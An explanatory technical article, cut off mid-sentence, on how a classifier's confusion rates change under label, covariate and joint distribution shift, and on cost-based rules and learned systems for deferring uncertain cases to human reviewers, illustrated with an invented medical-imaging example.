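# Estimating Which Classes a Classifier Confuses Under Distribution Shift, and When It Should Defer to a Human

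## Confusion rates and how a change in the data alters them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "inbox". A given classifier makes some kinds of mistake far more often than others. A program that names animals in photographs, for example, might often mistake wolves for huskies but rarely for parrots. If its users knew the rate of each kind of mistake, they could let the program act alone where serious mistakes are rare and have a person review the other cases. These rates are easy to measure on data whose true classes are recorded. They are much harder to determine on the data the classifier receives later, which often differ from the old data and usually lack recorded classes.

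The source data are the examples, each labelled with its true class, on which the developers trained and tested the classifier. The target data are the inputs the classifier receives in use. These usually have no labels because collecting them takes a lot of money and time, especially if the data keep changing (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*). Distribution shift is a difference between the source and target data.

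### Scores, verdicts and the confusion matrix

Most neural classifiers do not produce a class directly. They compute one raw number per class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into scores. With raw numbers o₁, …, o_K for K classes, the score of class i is

exp(oᵢ) / (exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K)).

The scores are all positive and sum to one. For example, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The vector of these scores is the softmax output. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such soft assignments from the hard assignment to a single class that many applications need. A program typically makes a hard assignment by picking the class with the highest score. That class is the classifier's prediction, written ŷ, and the true class is y.

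A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the prediction is right only if the scores are calibrated. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) defines calibrated scores as scores that match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 for a class belong to it. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that deep neural networks tend not to be calibrated after training. A safer way to learn how a classifier errs is to ignore the scores and tally its predictions against the labels.

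The result of the counting is a confusion matrix, a table with one cell for every pair of verdict and true class. Take an invented classifier that sorts medical images into benign, malignant and artefact, where an artefact is a picture spoiled by some fault such as glare. On the source data its developers find the following shares, with each column summing to one:

| | Truly benign | Truly malignant | Truly artefact |
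|---|---|---|---|
| Called benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Called malignant | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Called artefact | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose the classifier calls 10% of malignant images benign, and that 80% of the source images are benign, 10% malignant and 10% artefacts. Out of 1,000 source images, 100 are then malignant, and the classifier calls 10 of those benign. In total, it calls 735 images benign, of which 720 are actually benign, 10 are malignant and 5 are artefacts.

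Those 10 images give three different rates, depending on what one divides by. They make up 1% of all images. This is the joint rate, P(ŷ=i, y=j), here with i for benign and j for malignant. They are also 10% of the malignant images, which is the true-class confusion rate, P(ŷ=i | y=j). And they are 1.4% of the images called benign, which is the predicted-class confusion rate, P(y=j | ŷ=i). Bayes' formula links the rates:

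P(y=j | ŷ=i) = P(ŷ=i | y=j) · P(y=j) / Σₖ P(ŷ=i | y=k) · P(y=k).

The numerator is the joint rate, and the denominator is the share of all cases that the classifier labels i. In the example, the ratio is 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.735, or about 0.014.

A doctor who receives the prediction "benign" needs the predicted-class rate, which here is how often cases predicted benign are actually cancer. She cannot use the true-class rate directly because she does not know the patient's true class. She also cannot calculate the predicted-class rate from the true-class rate alone, because Bayes' formula also requires the class shares.

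People publish confusion matrices in all of these forms and don't always say clearly which one they used. The *confusion_matrix* function in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, can divide by the true class, the predicted class or the whole population, and gives raw counts by default. It puts the true classes in the rows, and its documentation warns that other references may lay out the axes differently. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026), a statistics paper on changing class shares, uses the joint form and puts the verdicts in the rows. The textbook by Zhang and colleagues defines each cell as a fraction of all predictions, which is the joint rate, but then multiplies the matrix by the class shares to get the share of each verdict, which is correct only for true-class rates. With the numbers above, doing this with joint rates gives 0.58 as the share of "benign"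 verdicts in the source data, when the correct share is 0.735.

### The same errors in a different mix of cases

Now the classifier moves to a referral clinic that sees sicker patients. Half of the images there are benign, 40% are malignant and 10% are artefacts. Suppose that it handles the images of each class exactly as before, so that every number in the matrix stays the same. Of 1,000 images it now calls 495 benign: 450 benign ones, 40 malignant ones and 5 artefacts. The verdict "benign" therefore hides a malignant case 8.1% of the time (0.040/0.495), against 1.4% before (0.010/0.735). The other predicted-class rates move too, as the shares of the true classes behind each verdict show, with the source data before the arrow and the target data after it:

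| | Truly benign | Truly malignant | Truly artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called benign | 98.0% → 90.9% | 1.4% → 8.1% | 0.7% → 1.0% |
| Called malignant | 41.6% → 10.4% | 55.2% → 88.3% | 3.2% → 1.3% |
| Called artefact | 14.4% → 8.3% | 4.5% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 75.0% |

At the clinic, about one in ten "malignant" predictions is a false alarm on a benign case, down from about four in ten. But an "artefact" prediction, which looks harmless, now misses a cancer one time in six.

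Writing Bayes' formula in odds makes the source of the change easier to see. When the classifier predicts "benign", the odds of malignant against benign are (0.10/0.90) × (malignant share/benign share). The first factor is a property of the classifier and stays the same, but the second depends on the patients and rises from 0.125 to 0.8, so the odds increase 6.4-fold.

The classifier's overall accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, falls only from 0.895 to 0.88, so someone watching accuracy alone would notice very little. Accuracy is the average of the rates on the diagonal of the matrix (0.90, 0.85 and 0.90), weighted by the class shares. In this example it equals 0.90 minus 0.05 times the malignant share, so it stays between 0.85 and 0.90 for any mix of classes.

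When a classifier is more accurate on some classes than on others, a change in class shares can change its overall accuracy, but this does not show which mistakes have become more common. Godau and colleagues trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on data with class imbalances of up to ten to one. Without adjustment, the networks' accuracy differed by as much as 0.18 from its value on the balanced development data. Accuracy can also rise. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists eight prediction tasks whose inputs and class shares had both drifted, and on six of them accuracy was higher on the later test data than on the validation data. Such gains can occur when the new data favour the majority classes, so a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a particular prediction is still as trustworthy as before.

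### What each kind of shift holds fixed

The move to the referral clinic is an example of label shift, in which the class shares change but the inputs within each class look as before. That is, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not, where x is the input. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia outbreak in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A hospital trains a classifier on a year of chest X-rays in which 0.1% of the patients have pneumonia. In January the disease becomes much more common, but its signs on an X-ray stay the same. According to Godau and colleagues, season, geography and the way researchers select their samples can all cause such changes. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* notes that medical studies often assume a disease is more common than it is in the general population.

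Under label shift, the true-class rates cannot change, as Lipton and colleagues show in a short proof. A fixed classifier uses only the input, so the true class can affect the prediction only through the input. Label shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged, so the distribution of predictions within each class is unchanged too. The joint rates and the predicted-class rates can change, as they did at the clinic. Label shift is the most tractable case because the matrix of true-class rates from the source data remains valid and only the new class shares are unknown. Under some conditions, one can recover those shares without labels.

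Covariate shift is the reverse assumption, that the inputs change but the probability of each class given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The pictures are darker, but the probability that a given dark picture shows a pedestrian has not changed.

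Covariate shift generally changes the predicted-class rates, even though P(malignant | x) stays the same for every input x. The predicted-class rate for "benign" is the average of P(malignant | x) over all the inputs that the classifier calls benign, so it depends on how common each kind of input is. Suppose that the 735 images called benign in the source data consist of 635 clear images, 4 of them malignant, and 100 borderline images, 6 of them malignant. The risk is 0.6% for a clear image and 6% for a borderline one. If the images called benign in the target data are half clear and half borderline, the predicted-class rate rises from 1.4% to 3.3%, although each image is as risky as before. The rate would stay the same if, for instance, all the inputs called benign were equally risky. The true-class rates can also change under covariate shift, since the malignant images may now include a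 larger share of hard ones.

Both assumptions can hold at once in special cases, such as when the input determines the class with certainty, as Zhang and colleagues note. Usually they conflict. Lipton and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts pneumonia only from whether the patient has a cough. During an epidemic, a cough becomes a much stronger sign of pneumonia, so P(y | x) changes, and anyone who assumed covariate shift would underestimate the risk.

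The choice between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift is often based on the direction of cause. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a reasonable assumption in diagnosis. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where today's atmospheric conditions lead to tomorrow's rain, so it makes little sense to treat a change in the frequency of rain as a label shift.

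Joint shift is any change that alters both P(y | x) and P(x | y). Zhang and colleagues show that the names for soft drinks vary across the United States, which they call an instance of concept shift. If "coke" means one brand in one town and any soft drink in another, the same photograph can have different correct labels in the two towns, and the set of photographs that belong under "coke" also differs. All of the confusion rates can then change, including the true-class rates. Garg and colleagues stress that without some restriction on the shift, P(y | x) in the target data could be anything.

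*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies joint shifts in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of the input times a function of the class. Any such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, a clinic might take on sicker patients and then begin to discard its darkest pictures. Tasche notes that researchers have criticised the assumptions of pure label shift and pure covariate shift as insufficient for common tasks.

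Two pairs of researchers disagreed about how often a change in class shares leaves the true-class rates unchanged. Their debate concerned ROC analysis, which compares two-class classifiers by their true and false positive rates, both of which are true-class rates. Webb and Ting (2004), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that the method may mislead if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different speeds. In the running example, suppose that nine in ten malignant cases are of a common type that the classifier calls benign 5% of the time, and the rest are of a rare type that it calls benign 55% of the time. The average is the 10% in the matrix. If the rare type grows to three in ten of the malignant cases at the clinic, the average doubles to 20%, and 15% of the cases called benign are then malignant, instead of 8.1%.

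Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the objection applies mainly to one of two general types of domain, and that the other type, where one may expect the rates to hold, includes interesting real cases. But they agreed that testing the assumption on real data is good advice. Experiments with artificial shifts are of limited help here. Godau and colleagues, for instance, produced their shifts by drawing different numbers of cases from each class, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* observes that label shift always holds when one reweights data by class, because nothing within a class has changed. Such an experiment measures the consequences of label shift well, but it cannot show whether a new hospital's patients would differ from the old ones only in how common each class is.

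## When a confusion rate justifies deferral

At the referral clinic in the running example, 8.1% of the images the classifier labels benign are malignant, against 1.4% in the source data. Deferral means handing a case to a person instead of acting on the classifier's verdict. To decide whether the higher rate justifies deferral, the clinic has to compare the harm it expects from acting on the benign verdicts with the burden of deferring those cases.

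### Chow's rule and unequal costs

The oldest form of this comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. It goes back to two papers by C. K. Chow, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and the program may also refuse to answer, at a fixed cost c. If the program gives input x the verdict i, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(y=i | x), and this is also the verdict's expected cost. The cheapest verdict is therefore the most probable class, and refusing is cheaper still when

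1 − maxᵢ P(y=i | x) > c.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the rule that a program should predict only if its confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is the penalty for a refusal as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake. At c = 0.1, the program needs a confidence of at least 90%. Lowering c leads to more refusals and fewer errors among the remaining cases. With three classes, the most probable one always has a probability of at least one third, so refusing is never worthwhile when c is above two thirds.

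Most real mistakes are not equally bad. Let L(i, j) be the cost of calling a case i when its true class is j. The expected cost of the verdict i is then

R(i | x) = Σⱼ L(i, j) · P(y=j | x),

and the program should defer when even the cheapest verdict has a higher expected cost than a human review. Chow's rule is the special case where L is 1 for every mistake and 0 for every right verdict.

In the running example, suppose that a missed malignancy has a loss of 50, whether the classifier called the image benign or an artefact. A review has a loss of 2, and other mistakes have a loss of 0. Assume for now that the reviewer always finds the true class. If an image classified as benign has probability p of being malignant, accepting that classification has an expected loss of 50p. A review has a lower loss when 50p is more than 2, so the deferral threshold is 2/50, or 4%.

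On the source data, a "benign" verdict carries a risk of 1.4% and an expected cost of 0.68, so the developers should accept it. At the clinic the risk is 8.1% and the expected cost 4.04, so the clinic should defer. "Artefact" verdicts are slightly above the threshold even on the source data, at 4.5%, and reach 16.7% at the clinic. "Malignant" verdicts can't miss a malignancy, so they need no review under these costs. The total cost per 1,000 images is:

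| Policy | Source data | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 750 | 3,000 |
| Review "artefact" verdicts only | 722 | 2,240 |
| Review "benign" and "artefact" verdicts | 1,692 | 1,230 |

If the clinic used the policy that was best on the source data, its total loss would be 2,240 instead of 1,230. Failing to notice the shift would add about one unit of loss per image, half the loss assigned to a review.

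A rough estimate of the new rate is enough to prevent this loss. If artefacts stay at 10% of the images and the matrix of true-class rates stays the same, the risk behind a "benign" verdict passes 4% when malignant cases make up about 25% of the images. A clinic that knows only that its malignant share is between 30% and 50% can therefore tell that it should defer. Mistakes close to the threshold also add little loss. Accepting a verdict with a 5% risk gives an average loss of 2.5, only 0.5 more than reviewing it.

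The example assigns no penalty to false alarms, so a program free to choose its verdicts could call every image malignant and never incur a penalty. The 4% threshold and the example both assume that the program can only accept the classifier's verdict or defer. A system that may also change verdicts needs a penalty for false alarms. At the clinic, about 92% of the images called benign are not malignant, so relabelling them all as malignant would incur an average penalty per image of 0.92 times the false-alarm penalty. This exceeds the 2-unit penalty for a review if the false-alarm penalty is more than about 2.2. Since a false alarm in medicine can lead to a biopsy, its penalty will usually be higher than that of a second look at the image, and deferral remains the better choice.

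### One rate for a verdict or one probability per case

The 8.1% is an average, so a clinic that knows only this number must defer all 495 "benign" verdicts in 1,000 images or none of them. Separate risk estimates for smaller groups can save money. In the earlier split of the 735 source images called benign, 4 malignant cases were among the clear images and 6 among the 100 borderline ones. Accepting all 735 verdicts costs 500, and reviewing them all costs 1,470. Reviewing only the borderline images costs 400, with 200 for the reviews and 200 for the four malignant cases among the clear images. The average risk across all 735 was 1.4%, well below the threshold, but the borderline images had a risk of 6% and were worth reviewing.

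The finest possible division gives each case its own probability, P(malignant | x). We can estimate the predicted-class rate, which averages these probabilities, by counting labelled cases, but we cannot count the frequency of cancer for an image that occurs only once. That probability has to come from a model, usually from the softmax output, and it is only as good as the model's calibration. The "malignant" score itself must be calibrated, because a classifier can have a well-calibrated top score and still divide the remainder wrongly between the other two classes.

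The individual probabilities also become miscalibrated when the data shift. Under label shift alone, without artefacts, the odds of malignancy rise 6.4-fold for each image, as they did for the "benign" verdicts as a group. An image with a calibrated malignant probability of 2% on the source data would then have a probability of about 12%. To defer at a true risk of 4%, the clinic would have to defer every image with a source score above about 0.65%. If it left the cut-off at 4%, it would accept images with a true risk of up to 21%.

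Many systems use only the highest score to decide whether to defer, which can lead to poor decisions when some errors cost more than others. Suppose the classifier calls two images benign, both with a score of 0.92, and the remaining 0.08 is on "malignant" for the first image and "artefact" for the second. If the scores are calibrated, accepting the benign verdict has an expected cost of 4 for the first image and 0 for the second. The clinic should review the first and accept the second, but no cut-off on the highest score can separate them. The highest score can also rank images in the wrong order. An image with scores of 0.60 for benign, 0.39 for artefact and 0.01 for malignant has an expected cost of only 0.5, well below the first image's 4, although the classifier is much less confident about it. A later section examines thresholds on the distance between softmax outputs, which are one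 attempt to use more than the highest score.

### A fixed number of reviews

A threshold sets the risk that the clinic accepts, but not the number of reviews. In the example, the 4% rule sends 111 of 1,000 source images to a person, all of them classified as "artefact". At the clinic, the same rule sends 615. A department that hired reviewers based on the source data would have more than five times the work it expected.

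If the number of reviews is fixed, the clinic should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save and review from the top until time runs out. Suppose reviewers have time for 200 reviews per 1,000 images. They should start with the 120 "artefact" verdicts, where a review saves an average of 8.3 units before subtracting its own cost, and use the remaining 80 reviews on "benign" verdicts, where the figure is 4.04. They will then find about 26 of the 60 malignant cases: all 20 among the "artefact" verdicts and about 6 of the 40 among the "benign" ones. Picking 200 of the 615 verdicts at random would find about 20. If the clinic also has a probability for each image, reviewers can use the last 80 reviews on the riskiest "benign" verdicts and find more than 6.

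The clinic can also use the list to estimate what another reviewer would be worth. The next case in line has an expected loss of 4.04, about twice the price of a review, so the clinic should hire more reviewers if it can get them at that price. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank the cases by the saving per minute of review.

The clinic can rank cases only if they can wait until the whole batch has arrived. When cases arrive one at a time, the clinic has to set a cut-off in advance and guess how many will exceed it, and a shift in the data makes that guess unreliable. Pearson (2024) observes in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a master's thesis on detecting bank fraud, that most methods for dividing cases between a program and human experts don't check whether the experts have time for them. Pearson divides the cases using constraint programming,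 which finds the best assignment that satisfies a list of hard limits. The method accounts for both the costs of errors and each reviewer's capacity.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

So far the reviewer has always been right. Suppose instead that reviewers miss a share h of the malignant cases that the classifier called benign, and let their other mistakes cost nothing, as before. A review of a "benign" verdict with risk p then costs 2 for the work plus 50hp for the malignant cases that get through anyway. The clinic should defer when

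50p > 2 + 50hp, that is, when p > 2 / (50(1 − h)).

At h = 0.1 the threshold rises only slightly, from 4% to 4.4%. At h = 0.6 it is 10%, so deferring the clinic's "benign" verdicts, 8.1% of which are malignant cases, is no longer worthwhile. The 495 reviews would cost 990 units, and the 24 of 40 malignant cases that the reviewers would still miss would cost another 1,200. The total of 2,190 exceeds the 2,000 that the clinic would lose by accepting every "benign" verdict. Review breaks even at h = 0.505, so it is worthwhile here only if the reviewers catch about half or more of the malignant cases that the classifier missed.

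The reviewers' errors can also change the order of the list. Reviewers might miss 60% of the malignant cases among the "artefact" verdicts, perhaps because glare hides the lesion from them too, but only 10% of those among the "benign" verdicts. Reviewing an "artefact" verdict would then save 3.3 units on average, and reviewing a "benign" one would save 3.6, so the "benign" verdicts should come first even though they carry half the risk.

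The definition of h covers only cases that the classifier has called benign. A reviewer's average miss rate over all malignant cases can be far lower, because some tumours are faint and both the classifier and the person overlook them. At the clinic, 400 of 1,000 images are malignant, and the classifier calls 40 of those benign. If the reviewers miss 60% of these 40 cases and 5% of the other 360, they miss 24 plus 18, or 42 of the 400, an average of 10.5%. Using this average in the formula would give a threshold of 4.5% instead of the correct 10%, and the clinic would defer the "benign" verdicts when it shouldn't.

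Measuring h properly takes many labelled images, because the classifier's misses are rare. In the source data, only 10 of every 1,000 images are malignant ones called benign, so collecting even 40 of these misses requires about 4,000 labelled images. The reviewers should also see the cases as they will in daily use. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver disease discussed below, warns that showing radiologists an AI system's output can bias them without their noticing. If the clinic's reviewers will know that the classifier called an image benign, a test that hides this from them may give the wrong h.

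With an imperfect reviewer, the general rule compares two expected costs of error. Let M be the class that the person names and c the price of the review. The system should defer when

minᵢ Σⱼ L(i, j) · P(y=j | x) > c + Σₖ Σⱼ L(k, j) · P(M=k, y=j | x).

The right-hand side of the rule contains the human's confusion matrix for inputs like x, weighted by the same losses as the classifier's. Applying the rule requires knowing how both the classifier and the human err on the target data.

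### Learning the rule from human decisions

Learning to defer skips the separate estimates and trains a program to make the deferral decision from examples of past human answers. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier together with a rejector, a function that decides whether the classifier or the expert handles each case. They assume that each training input comes with its true class and an expert's answer. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's top class.

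Their method adds one extra output to the neural network, for "defer", so that a problem with K classes has K + 1 softmax scores. For each training example, the loss is

−log(score of the true class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · log(score of "defer").

The first term raises the score of the true class, and the second raises the "defer" score on inputs that the expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with a flexible enough network and unlimited data, training on both terms produces the best rule. Each class score then equals P(y | x), and the "defer" score equals the expert's chance of being right, both divided by the same number. If the top class has a probability of 0.92 and the expert is right 95% of the time on such inputs, the "defer" score is slightly higher and the case goes to the expert.

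Training the two parts together helps when the network is small or data are scarce, because the classifier can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint system reached 70.1% accuracy, while a system that trained a classifier and a model of the expert separately and compared their confidence reached 62.3%.

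They also used real human answers from CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowdworker labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They drew a simulated average worker's answers from these labels. This worker was right 95.2% of the time, ranging from 91.0% for cats to 97.8% for horses. The joint system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the system with separate models, but it sent 48% of the images to the human, compared with about 21%. The comparison set the cost of human work at zero, so it doesn't show which system would be better at a realistic price per review.

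Deferring to a human can widen the gap in error rates between groups, even when the human is equally accurate on both. In a hate speech test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert with 90% accuracy both on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate 0.226 higher when they were in African-American English. When a confidence rule divided the tweets between the classifier and the expert, this gap roughly doubled, to 0.449. The rule determines which tweets each one handles, so averaging their separate error rates does not give the team's error rate.

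Pair-specific costs fit into the same framework. For a truly malignant image in the running example, "benign" and "artefact" would each cost 50, "malignant" would cost 0, and "defer" would cost 2 if the reviewer catches the cancer and 52 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag give a version of their loss for costs like these, but most of their analysis and experiments count all mistakes equally. Training with the example's costs would cause the problem described earlier, producing a program that labels every image malignant, unless false alarms also had a cost.

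A person's answer can do more than replace the classifier's. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, multiply the two sources of evidence. Let φᵢⱼ be the share of cases of true class j that the person calls i, which makes φ a matrix of true-class confusion rates for a human. If the person answers i and the classifier's calibrated score for class j is sⱼ, the combined probability of class j is

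φᵢⱼ · sⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ · sₖ.

The image has scores of 0.92 for benign and 0.08 for malignant. If a reviewer who recognises 95% of benign images and misses 10% of malignant ones also calls it benign, the risk of malignancy falls from 8% to 0.9%. If the reviewer instead misses 60% of malignant images, the risk falls only to 5.2%, which is still above the 4% threshold at which a further review by a perfect reviewer would be justified.

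On CIFAR-10H, Kerrigan and colleagues combined a model's predictions with human labels. The model was wrong on 6.10% of the images, the human labels on 4.62%, and the combination on 2.85%. On a set of distorted photographs in 16 classes, the error rates were 11.1% for the model, 9.99% for the person and 6.62% for the combination. They found that as few as ten labelled examples were enough to estimate the person's confusion matrix and the model's calibration well. With so few examples, most cells of the matrix are empty, so they first assumed that the person is usually right, then adjusted the estimate using the data. The combination needs a human answer for each image, so it doesn't reduce human work by itself. A clinic could apply it to the cases it has already chosen to defer.

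The formula assumes that, within each true class, the person's answer is independent of the classifier's scores. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that an ordinary confusion matrix can describe the person only under this assumption. The same issue arises with h. If the person tends to miss the same tumours as the classifier, the average miss rate is too optimistic for the images where the two are supposed to correct each other. Kerrigan and colleagues consider the assumption unlikely to hold exactly, but they found only a weak dependence in their two datasets, which contain photographs of everyday objects. It would be risky to expect the same of tumours that are hard for anyone to see.

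CoDoC, published in 2023, is the best-known attempt in medicine to divide cases between doctors and an existing diagnostic model. It relies on the model's confidence scores. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes CoDoC as a way to use the complementary strengths of radiologists and AI tools, and applies a similar idea to CT scans of patients with liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early fibrosis. A decision model that accounted for this reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. Because the radiologists and the model were better at different stages, a single accuracy figure for each would not have been enough to divide the cases well.

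How a system measures its own uncertainty also affects how much work it leaves to people. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an uncertainty estimate to learning to defer and tested it on several diagnoses. For fluid around the lungs, their system deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without the estimate. Both versions reached an F1 score of 0.96, which combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of true cases found.

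All these learned rules are limited by their training data. Pearson argues that learning to defer works poorly when the data drift, because the model is then often wrong with high confidence. The remedy in the thesis is to estimate how similar each case is to the training data, then either lower the model's confidence in unfamiliar cases or use prediction sets (covered below) to send them straight to a person. A rule built from explicit confusion rates is easier to update, at least under label shift. The clinic can put its new class shares into Bayes' formula and recalculate the rule in a minute, whereas a trained rejector has the old class shares built into its weights.

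### Reviewers with few records, changing rosters and tired eyes

Training a rejector as Mozannar and Sontag describe takes thousands of answers from the reviewer. A hospital with many doctors, some of them new, will not have these. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, try to use only a few dozen answers per person. They train one network to predict, from a small sample of a person's past answers, whether that person will be right about a new image. They use its predictions to fill in the missing answers for the whole training set, then train the deferral system on the completed data.

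The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts, each perfect on eight of the ten classes and wrong on the other two. With 100 labels per expert, the two main versions of the system were 88.8% and 89.1% accurate, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82.0% for the experts alone. On German traffic signs, 86 labels per expert raised accuracy from 74.8% to 92.9%. The results held for experts who were not included in training.

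However, the simulated experts make the task easier than it would be in a hospital. Each is consistently right or wrong about an entire class, so ten labels per class reveal almost everything about an expert. Assessing a doctor who misses some melanomas and finds others would take many more labels. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to noise in the first few labels and needs a sample in which the expert errs consistently. They also deliberately chose a weak classifier because a nearly perfect one would leave the experts nothing to do.

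In the same study, when the experts were perfect on only two of the ten classes, one version of the system fell 3.6 percentage points below the classifier working alone, and a version that did not adapt to the individual expert fell 11.8 points below it. These losses come from wrong estimates of what the expert knows. In principle, a correct deferral rule would never do harm, because it would ask such an expert only about the two classes that the expert knows. This result is another form of the h = 0.6 problem, and it suggests that a clinic should test whether its reviewers improve on the classifier's verdicts before it builds a system that assumes they do.

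Even a well-estimated h describes only the people who were on duty during the test. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works, with experts who come and go and whose skills change. After each case, the system gets feedback only on the option it chose. If it deferred to one expert, it gets no feedback on whether the classifier or another expert would have been right. It therefore has to choose at random now and then to detect experts who have improved. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the paper proves that the total excess loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed strategy, grows no faster than T to the power of 2/3. The bound on the average excess loss per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, falling tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

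In one experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news reports into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics at the start and gradually lost them while learning the other two. The system mostly asked experts about topics they knew at the time, and its accuracy rose during the drift. Another experiment used noisy CIFAR-10 images and three groups of human annotators. The annotators' answers were degraded outside certain classes so that each group was right only about 44% of the time. The system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5.

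The learned system's advantage is less impressive given that it sent about 95% of the images to an expert, while the confidence rule sent about 55%. With the low penalty set for each consultation, the learned system still had the lower average penalty overall, 0.395 against 0.413, but a higher consultation penalty could reverse the order. The experts' availability and skill also stayed fixed in this experiment, so the evidence on changing experts comes from simulated ones. In practice, the method also needs feedback after each accepted verdict on whether it was right, and a clinic seldom learns this about patients it has sent home. The section on labelled samples discusses this gap in the records.

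A reviewer's accuracy can change within a single day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou et al. also found nine CIFAR-10H crowdworkers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second half of a session.

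The mammogram figures concern false alarms, which the running example gives no weight, so they would not change its threshold. If the miss rate h also drifts, the threshold changes with it. Suppose h is 0.2 in the morning and 0.6 in the late afternoon. The threshold then rises from 5% to 10% over the day, so the clinic's "benign" verdicts, at 8.1%, justify review in the morning but not in the late afternoon. If the patient can wait, holding the late-afternoon images until the next morning would be better than accepting their verdicts without review.

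Mou and colleagues let the expert's chance of being right vary over time instead of treating it as fixed. One version of their system has a separate "defer" output for each step of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which remembers earlier steps, and also receives the expert's most recent known result. For CIFAR-10, they simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators over 50 steps. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, the recurrent version raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with only 200 answers per annotator, they could not distinguish the smallest gain from chance.

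Mou and colleagues obtained larger differences on chest X-rays, where the simulated radiologist tired over each working day and recovered less towards the end of the week. They measured the probability that the system ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. Averaged over 14 findings, this probability rose from 0.792 with ordinary learning to defer to 0.837 with a separate "defer" output per step. They took the shape of the decline from a published study of fatigue in radiology, but amplified it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to what a real department could expect.

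Most of the benefit came from knowing the expert's usual pattern over the day. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's results in the CIFAR-10 test, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that pattern, for instance when their accuracy dropped suddenly and temporarily. A clinic could therefore measure h separately for mornings and afternoons and use two thresholds, without any neural network. But a system that has stopped deferring to a tired reviewer gets no more results from that person, so it cannot detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check for one.

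Their simulated experts also have the same chance of error on every image at a given time, whereas real fatigue may add the most errors on difficult images, which are the ones a good deferral rule sends to people. The method also assumes that only the expert changes, while the relation between inputs and classes stays fixed. At the referral clinic both could change at once, since sicker patients would lead to more deferrals and therefore longer days for the reviewers.

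## Estimating the rates when only the class mix changes

The example so far has taken the referral clinic's class shares as given: 50% benign, 40% malignant and 10% artefacts. A real clinic has no labels for its new images, so it doesn't know these shares and can't calculate the 8.1% risk that comes with a "benign" verdict. If the change is a pure label shift, the clinic can estimate the shares from the classifier's verdicts on the new images and the confusion matrix that the developers measured on the source data.

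### From verdict shares to class shares

Let M be the matrix of true-class rates, q the unknown class shares in the target data, and μ the shares of target images that receive each verdict. Every class contributes to every verdict in proportion to its size, so

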